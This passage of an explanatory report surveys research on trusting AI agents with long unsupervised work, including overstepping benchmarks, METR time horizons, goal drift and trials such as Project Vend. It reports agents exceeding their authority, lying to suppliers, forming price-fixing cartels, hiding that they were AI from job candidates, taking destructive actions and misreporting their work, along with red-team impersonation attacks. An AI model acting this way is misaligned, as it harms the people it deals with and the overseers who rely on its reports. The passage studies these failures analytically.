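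Four models attempted every task, using three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, the harness and how long the model reasoned. The harness alone made a difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the harnesses and 19% with the third. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

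Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents were therefore not reliably more careful when overstepping caused direct harm.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The agents decided when to ask, so asking may not have caused the whole difference. The simulated user refused every request that went beyond the agent's authority. Yan's volunteers often approved such requests, so consulting a real person might help less.

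Some agents overstep because they act before finding out whether they're allowed to. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests company agents on tasks where they must look up the policy to learn whether an action is authorised. In runs where the action wasn't authorised, agents across all models did something harmful before they had enough evidence 32.8% of the time. The rate was 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than most of those in the other experiments. The four strongest set-ups made the right decision at least 97% of the time once they had enough evidence. That figure covers only the runs in which agents chose to gather the evidence first, and those may have been easier. But it suggests that requiring a policy check before each sensitive action could prevent many of the remaining errors.

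### Whether access changes behaviour

One view is that access only exposes a disposition the agent already had, as an unlocked safe might expose a dishonest employee. Cartagena and Teixeira's blocking experiment fits this view, since the models kept attempting forbidden calls whether or not the calls could succeed. The zeros in the experiments on bank transfers and missing rules fit it too, since they don't show what the models would have done with more access.

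Access also appears to change behaviour. Giving GPT-5 a way to flag faulty tasks made it cheat far less on the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that tools weakened the refusal signal inside most of their models, although the wording also changed, which makes this evidence less clear. The chance of an attempt, a, therefore depends on both the model and the tools it has.

A company can't measure *a* in an advisory job and assume it will stay the same in an open-world one. It would learn more by giving the agent the tools from the open-world job in a copy of the payment system and counting its attempts.

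### Simulated tools and chosen tasks

Even that test would have limits, because an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Caldwell and colleagues point out that their security tasks resemble a well-known kind of hacking game. A model that noticed this might be more careful than it would be with a real client, or it might treat the restrictions as part of the game. Their experiment can't show which is more likely.

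The researchers also chose tasks that invite overstepping. Zhang and colleagues started from publicly reported failures, and every *ScopeBench* task makes the agent choose between reaching the goal and staying within the limits. Rates such as 19.2% are useful for comparing models and restrictions, but they don't predict how often an agent will overstep in ordinary work. Yu and colleagues tested two models, already old by 2026, on one kind of task, so their 85% figure is an especially poor guide to current systems.

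The experiments are also much too small to show that an agent can be trusted with the most demanding jobs. If a model completed all 286 of Zhang and colleagues' tasks without overstepping, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it oversteps in fewer than about 1% of runs on similar tasks. Each run has at most 35 steps, so the model would have taken at most about 10,000 steps without overstepping, while the open-world payment job needed 750,000.

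## Experiments that lengthen the run

The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested worked for at most 35 steps, but running a company's purchasing for a quarter could take thousands. A longer task may be more than the agent can finish, the agent may get worse at its work as it goes on, or its aims may drift from the ones its principals gave it. Researchers have far more data on how long a task models can finish than on whether their aims drift.

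### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times they took when they succeeded. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times.

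METR next fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which p is 0.5, where the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β. At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

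An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an illustrative β of 0.6 has a 35% chance of finishing a task that takes a person 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 97 minutes, roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the curve held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

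The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

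*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

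One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Many decisions in an open-world job are like this. If a purchasing agent drops a supplier, the company may not learn for a year whether that was wise.

### Disputes over the measure

The time horizon relies on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes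 to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that human time might stop predicting difficulty again on tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

Errors in the measured times people take to complete tasks affect the estimated time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

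The sharpest criticism, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI at work. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so Naam inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, these inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

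Naam's critics replied that the index may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length, so it has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks would therefore make the internal figures a poor measure of skill. But they belong in the count when the question is how long to leave an agent alone, because an unsupervised agent will meet them too, and agents often overstep their permissions when no permitted approach works.

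Some gap between benchmarks and real work is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its professionals know as little about the project as a new employee would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

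### What a 50% horizon leaves out

Even an accurate 50% horizon would be a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone. Failing half the time is acceptable if someone checks each result and discards the bad ones, but nobody does this during an unsupervised run.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company could safely delegate the first group if it knew which tasks were in it, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

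The measure also doesn't apply to long runs of short jobs. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, paying 5,000 invoices over a quarter is a task of a few minutes. The important measurements for such a job are how often the agent gets an invoice wrong and whether its error rate rises by the end of the run.

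The scoring also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from effects outside the task's scope. METR's staff do look for agents that cheat the scoring, and they correct the results when they find them. But the published horizon still measures capability, and a longer horizon mainly gives companies a stronger reason to let agents work unsupervised.

### Whether skill decays during a run

To see whether agents get worse over time, Sinha and colleagues needed a job in which every step was equally hard. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't need to plan or know any facts.

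Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But after 15 turns, even the best model tested, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, whereas people usually improve with practice at this kind of work.

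The length of the run and the model's own earlier errors both contributed to the fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

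Larger models kept going for longer but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Reasoning before answering removed the effect and greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four additions in one turn, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. This is encouraging for current agents, most of which reason. But an addition is either right or wrong, and a model can recover from an old mistake by recalculating the total. It's less clear that reasoning would help an agent recover from earlier choices that were only slightly unwise.

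### Erratic and systematic failures

An agent that fails late in a run may be making random errors or erring consistently in one direction, and the difference affects how much harm builds up. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that the random share of error grows with the length of a model's reasoning. But models reason longest about the hardest questions, so difficulty might explain the whole increase.

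The paper compared different attempts by the same model at the same science question or software repair, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. When an attempt ran longer than the model's median for that question, a markedly larger share of the error was random, though accuracy was almost the same. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share. A long attempt may therefore be more a sign of trouble than its cause. An operator could have a person check any run that is taking much longer than usual.

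Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

These results are easy to over-read because they measure what share of the error is random, not how large the error is. If training cut a model's squared bias from 0.20 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.15, the random share would rise from 50% to 75%, even though total error would halve and systematic error would fall by three quarters.

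Second, the paper measures randomness across repeated runs, not within one. Suppose a company ran the same purchasing job 30 times. In some runs the agent might overpay for speed all quarter, and in others it might wait too long for low prices all quarter. The paper's method would classify most of this error as random. But within each run the agent would make the same mistake on every order, so the losses would add up just as they do with a fixed bias. If the company ran the job only once, there would be no other runs with opposite errors to offset those losses.

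### Whether aims drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent keeps its goal during a single run. Four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each managed a simulated investment fund, with one step per quarter of trading. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each available share served only one of these goals. The agent then received emails and news articles promoting the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

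The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its money into shares that serve its goal without the pressure, and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. After 30 steps, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's training, for example through a message that a change of course would help pensioners.

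Another version varied the length of the run. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch permanently to cutting emissions. The longer it had spent on profit, the worse it did at switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its assigned goal after 64 steps, when the run had passed 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Most failures were omissions, and agents bought the right new shares more reliably than they sold the old ones.

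To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so it was not simply due to the instruction being far back in the text. When they kept the messages to the agent but turned its own past replies into gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have been imitating their own past behavior, much as Sinha and colleagues' models imitated their own wrong sums. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

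### Drift passed from one agent to another

Newer models mostly don't drift under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without reasoning. All stuck to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. The newer models had the original instructions and a full record of what GPT-4o mini had done.

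| What the model took over | Steps inherited | Further steps | Models that consistently returned to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run under pressure | 30 | 10 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| A run with a change of goal | 26 | 10 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| A longer run with a change of goal | 42 | 10 | GPT-5.1 |

A model that doesn't drift on its own may continue another agent's drift, and it seems to have more trouble recovering when the bad record is longer. Companies often pass work between agents, for instance to a cheaper model for routine steps, and testing an agent only on its own runs won't show how it behaves after taking over a poor record from another. How well a model followed instructions in general didn't predict whether it would resist inherited drift. Qwen3 was among the better models at following the operator's goal over a user's contradictory request, yet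 it was one of the most likely to inherit drift.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its instructions and told it to cut emissions. Qwen3 kept pursuing profit, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

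Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones while messages urged them to put the sickest first. After taking over a drifting run under pressure, only Qwen3 kept departing noticeably from the assigned ranking. The other models may have recovered because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift here means only departure from the assigned goal. An agent that began putting the sickest patients first would be disobeying the hospital, but many people would trust it more for doing so.

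The results that showed no drift come from few runs. Ten runs of 30 steps make 300 steps, which at best rules out a drift rate above about 1 in 100 per step, while the open-world payment job needed an overstepping rate no higher than 1 in 250,000. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether small value errors compound

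Skill errors can compound, as Sinha and colleagues showed, at least in models that answer without reasoning.

The drift experiments come close to showing the same for value errors, since a record of serving the wrong goal led some models to keep serving it. But they didn't start with a small error. The agents faced two opposite goals and, in most versions, constant pressure to choose the wrong one, and those that inherited drift took over a portfolio that was already badly wrong. Nobody measured whether a small error grew during the run, for example from 2% off course at step 10 to 5% at step 50.

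Some of the drift may have been misunderstanding rather than a change of aims. Several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested named the correct goal and invested new money correctly, but kept their old shares. GPT-5-mini had apparently misunderstood the job, because it went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently when the instructions spelled out that the budget included existing holdings.

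An experiment to separate the two would need errors of value and errors of skill that are equally small at the start. For example, if a company will pay up to $100 for each day sooner that an order arrives, researchers could give copies of a purchasing agent records of 10, 100 or 1,000 past orders. Some records would be perfect, some would contain arithmetic mistakes, and some would contain orders where the buyer paid $120 a day for speed, with the overpayments costing the company as much in total as the mistakes. Each copy would then choose between new offers, and researchers could infer from its choices how much it would now pay to get an order a day sooner.

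If only the agent's skill had suffered, its choices would scatter more widely around $100. A value error that persisted without growing would keep its choices near $120 however long it worked, while one that compounded would push them to $130, then $150. The instruction about the $100 rate would have to stay in the agent's context throughout, because if its software drops a rule from its summary, the agent can look as though its aims have changed.

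The researchers should also restart some of the agents with an empty record. If their figure returned immediately to $100, the error would be in the record, not the model, and a company could contain it by restarting its agents every few hundred orders. The agents would then lose whatever useful experience they had gathered. If the figure stayed at $120, restarting wouldn't help.

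## Trials of agents running a business or acting for people

An AI agent that handled purchasing for three months would deal with suppliers, customers and colleagues, many of whom would want something from it. Laboratory experiments mostly leave such people out or simulate them for a few steps. Since 2025, a few trials have given agents a broad goal or general role and left them among real people for weeks or months. These trials are closer to an open-world job than laboratory experiments are, but they are much less controlled.

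### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

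Claudius lost money, although it was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused orders for sensitive items. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

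Anthropic expected better tools and newer models to fix many of these mistakes. A stranger episode, which is harder to classify, began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what set this off or how Claudius recovered.

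In the second phase, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also added software for tracking customers, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and expanded the business to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

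Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. This agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks Seymour had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both agents ran on the same model.

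In the second phase, Claudius could pay for things only through a person. It could still lose money by giving away stock, and both agents could lose money by making promises. When an engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, the agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but after a report of shoplifting it offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A company that wants to limit an agent's access to money therefore has to consider the agent's power to set prices, issue refunds and make commitments, as well as its access to the bank.

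Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, Futurism reported.

### Shops and cafés with staff

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. By August 2025, it had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents making all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona.

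The AI agent Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input. It also describes Luna consulting a human board when a tool breaks or when it is unsure about strategy. The post is the agent's own account, and agents often misreport what they have done.

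Some of the resulting errors were harmless. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. Luna caused a more serious problem when recruiting staff. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it didn't tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This may well have served the shop's interests, but candidates had good reason to want to know who would be managing them, and Luna gave that less weight than filling the job.

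### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let researchers rerun a business from the same starting point. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, researches products and checks its balance. It also directs a second agent that stands in for the people who would stock the machine and collect the cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, which lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, and averages each model's score over five runs. In a related contest, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete and can email one another.

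As the models became better at making money, some also used more dishonest methods. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that Fable 5 colludes more.

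In the next contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran simulated vending businesses on the same busy street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record. It invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers and ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds. It also broke the most agreements, with 11 against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site summarising TechCrunch. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet for a week while Kimi K3 lost business to both rivals.

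These may not have been value errors. In at least one version of the test from 2026, the model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which a model might treat as permission to play a ruthless game. In its own audit, published days earlier, Anthropic had found Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business, as people can tell a video game from life. If they can't, a model that cheats simulated suppliers may also cheat real ones.

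### Agents among strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people want an agent's files, its owner's secrets or control of the agent itself, whereas Claudius's customers mostly wanted cheap goods. The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email and persistent files, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

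One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from Ash's owner, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its own email setup and reported success. Ash's owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Small changes in a request often changed whether an agent complied. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, but when a researcher asked for the whole email containing it, Jarvis sent the number along with bank and medical details. Another agent, Ash, noticed when a stranger in its usual channel took its owner's display name. But when the same person opened a new private channel under that name, Ash obeyed orders to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access.

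Another researcher complained, with good reason, that Ash had named six people in a public post without their consent. Ash offered to remove the name, but the researcher rejected each remedy as inadequate. Ash then erased names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server. It stayed only because its owner stepped in.

The agents also resisted many attacks. They refused to forge an email's sender and ignored commands hidden in images or encoded text. One agent warned another that a researcher's harmless-looking requests formed a suspicious pattern.

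Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom an agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. The study shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't record every failed attempt. It is also weak evidence about long unsupervised runs, because people prompted most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to start.

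### Few runs and helpful hosts

Project Vend's improvement is hard to explain for a similar reason. Between the two phases, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the management, and its employees grew tired of haggling. There was no second shop in which only one of these changed. Cheaper tests of spending can have the same weakness. For example, *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) used small budgets and simulated sellers, but reported only one scored run for each task and set-up.

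Failures also did unusually little harm because of who hosted the trials. Andon Labs backed the shops, and Anthropic's staff were happy with their tungsten cubes. A real supplier might have sued over a broken promise, so the trials may understate the harm failures would do. But they may also overstate some failures, because ordinary customers probably wouldn't spend months trying to trick a vending machine.

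The results also don't separate the effects of skill, pressure and values. Claudius may have sold cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked their cost, or because it put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems. *MemeEconomy* (2026) suggests a way to isolate the effect of pressure. Its agents choose what to post in a simulated market for internet memes, some of them harmful, under either low pressure or a threat to their survival. Project Vend could have run one shop under threat of bankruptcy and another without it. If the agents treated customers equally well in both, pressure would be unlikely to explain any dishonesty.

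### Where instructions run out

An agent that runs a business can face too many possible situations for its designers to write a rule for each. If purchases can differ in just 30 yes-or-no respects, there are more than a billion kinds of purchase. The people who set up Claudius could not have been expected to write a rule about onion contracts, or to foresee the vote in which an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir was now the chief executive.

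Economists know this as the problem of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee every circumstance or describe it precisely enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that the objective a designer gives an AI is incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract would need a reward r(x, y) that correctly scores every possible response y to every possible input x, and no one can write down such a reward.

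Incomplete contracts between people usually work because laws and norms outside the contract fill the gaps. A company can tell a human buyer to "get the best price" without adding that the buyer mustn't forge a rival's quote, because the buyer knows the law, the customs of the trade and what the employer would say if it found out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can likewise interpret a brief instruction in light of the norms around it. On this view, an agent that reads "maximise your balance" as permission to lie has misunderstood the instruction by treating an incomplete contract as complete.

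An agent in an open-world job therefore has to infer what its principals would want if they had thought about the case. It also has to consider people who never agreed to the contract, such as Luna's job candidates. Their interests can conflict with what the principals want, since an owner might be happy to profit from a lie. Open-world jobs demand so much trust largely because people have to rely on the agent to consider both.

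### Rules or judgement

One response is to narrow the job until rules can cover it. For example, the agent may buy only from listed suppliers, below a set price, and must stop whenever something falls outside the rules. For routine work, rules can work better than an AI's judgment. In *AutoVend* (2026), five language-model agents each managed 20 simulated vending machines with a shared warehouse, and four of them did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

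The other response is to give the system good values and teach it to use judgement. Even following rules takes some judgement. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test built from the work of a large payments company, points out that a business's rules are scattered across manuals, FAQs and temporary notices, so an agent must first work out which one applies. Rules written in ordinary language are also ambiguous. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has no "ground truth" for marking answers.

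*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts an earlier Anthropic experiment that trained some models on a detailed list of principles and others on a single instruction to do roughly what is good for humanity. The single instruction worked surprisingly well, and made models better at recognising harm than ordinary training on human feedback did. The detailed list gave developers finer control over particular behaviours. These results favour using both, although the experiment tested chatbots rather than agents that can spend money.

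Anthropic's 2026 constitution, its equivalent of the Model Spec, relies more on judgement than on rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes passages from it saying that rules are predictable and easy to evaluate, but that following them rigidly can turn out badly in unforeseen situations. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise leaves Claude to weigh the considerations.

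OpenAI started from a more explicit hierarchy of rules but has moved in the same direction. Its October 2026 post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries and treats instructions as ordinarily the best evidence of what people want. It retired much of its detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

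Both companies thus set firm limits and let the model use discretion within them. The main difference is that OpenAI wants that discretion guided more by what the people instructing the model intend, and Anthropic more by the model's own sense of what is right. That difference could matter for a purchasing agent whose employer would welcome a lie to a supplier, though both companies value honesty in their documents.

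### The case against relying on judgement

Judgement is much harder to test than obedience to a rule. A program can check every sale against the rule "never sell below cost", but it can't check whether an agent weighed a customer's complaint fairly, and people may disagree about the answer. Tests can also cover only situations that somebody thought of, while judgement matters most in unforeseen ones. Opus 5 behaved differently in Vending-Bench Arena than in Anthropic's audit, which shows how far a model's behaviour can vary between settings. METR's finding that models are weaker at work needing judgement than at coding is another reason for caution.

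An AI that is allowed to make exceptions can make the wrong ones. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it while calling it market stabilisation. In one run, it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. The model evidently knew price-fixing was wrong, so teaching it more about ethics might not have helped. Shapira and colleagues relate Ash's destruction of its email set-up to research on human misconduct, which finds that people do harm more easily when they believe they have a good moral reason.

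People can also exploit an agent's discretion. Claudius's customers got discounts by arguing for them, and the researcher who shamed Ash won one concession after another. An agent that can't grant refunds will treat some customers unfairly, but nobody can talk it into refunds they aren't owed.

### Deciding when to ask

A company can combine the two responses by letting an agent decide small matters and making it ask about large ones. Suppose the purchasing agent meets a case its instructions don't cover, and asking a manager costs $40 in time and delay. If the agent has a probability p of deciding wrongly, and a wrong decision costs L dollars, then deciding alone costs p × L on average. When p is less than 40/L, deciding alone is cheaper than asking.

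| Cost of a wrong decision | Highest error rate at which the agent should decide alone |
|---|---|
| $250 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 4% |
| $99,000 | 0.04% |

An agent with mediocre judgment can safely handle the $250 cases, but an agent handling the $99,000 cases would have to be right about 2,499 times in 2,500. The calculation assumes that the manager always answers correctly, though Yan's volunteers did not. It also assumes that the agent realises when its instructions don't cover a case, but neither Claudius nor Seymour noticed anything unusual about the onions.

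Software can enforce a spending limit even if the agent notices nothing wrong. But a $1,000 limit would have allowed the onion contract, which was for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. A rule against agreeing on prices for later delivery would have blocked the contract. But it would also have stopped Claudius from taking payment in advance for special orders, which was one way it avoided being cheated.

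## The operating record of driverless cars and robots

People often say that physical action demands more trust than anything an AI does on a screen, partly because a company can cap what its AI purchasing agent spends in a day but can't similarly cap the harm a car does in a second. Driverless cars have the longest public record for testing this claim. Robots run by language models have a much shorter record, mostly from laboratories.

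### Why physical action seems different

A company can restore a deleted file and may recover a mistaken payment, but nobody can undo a death or a serious injury.

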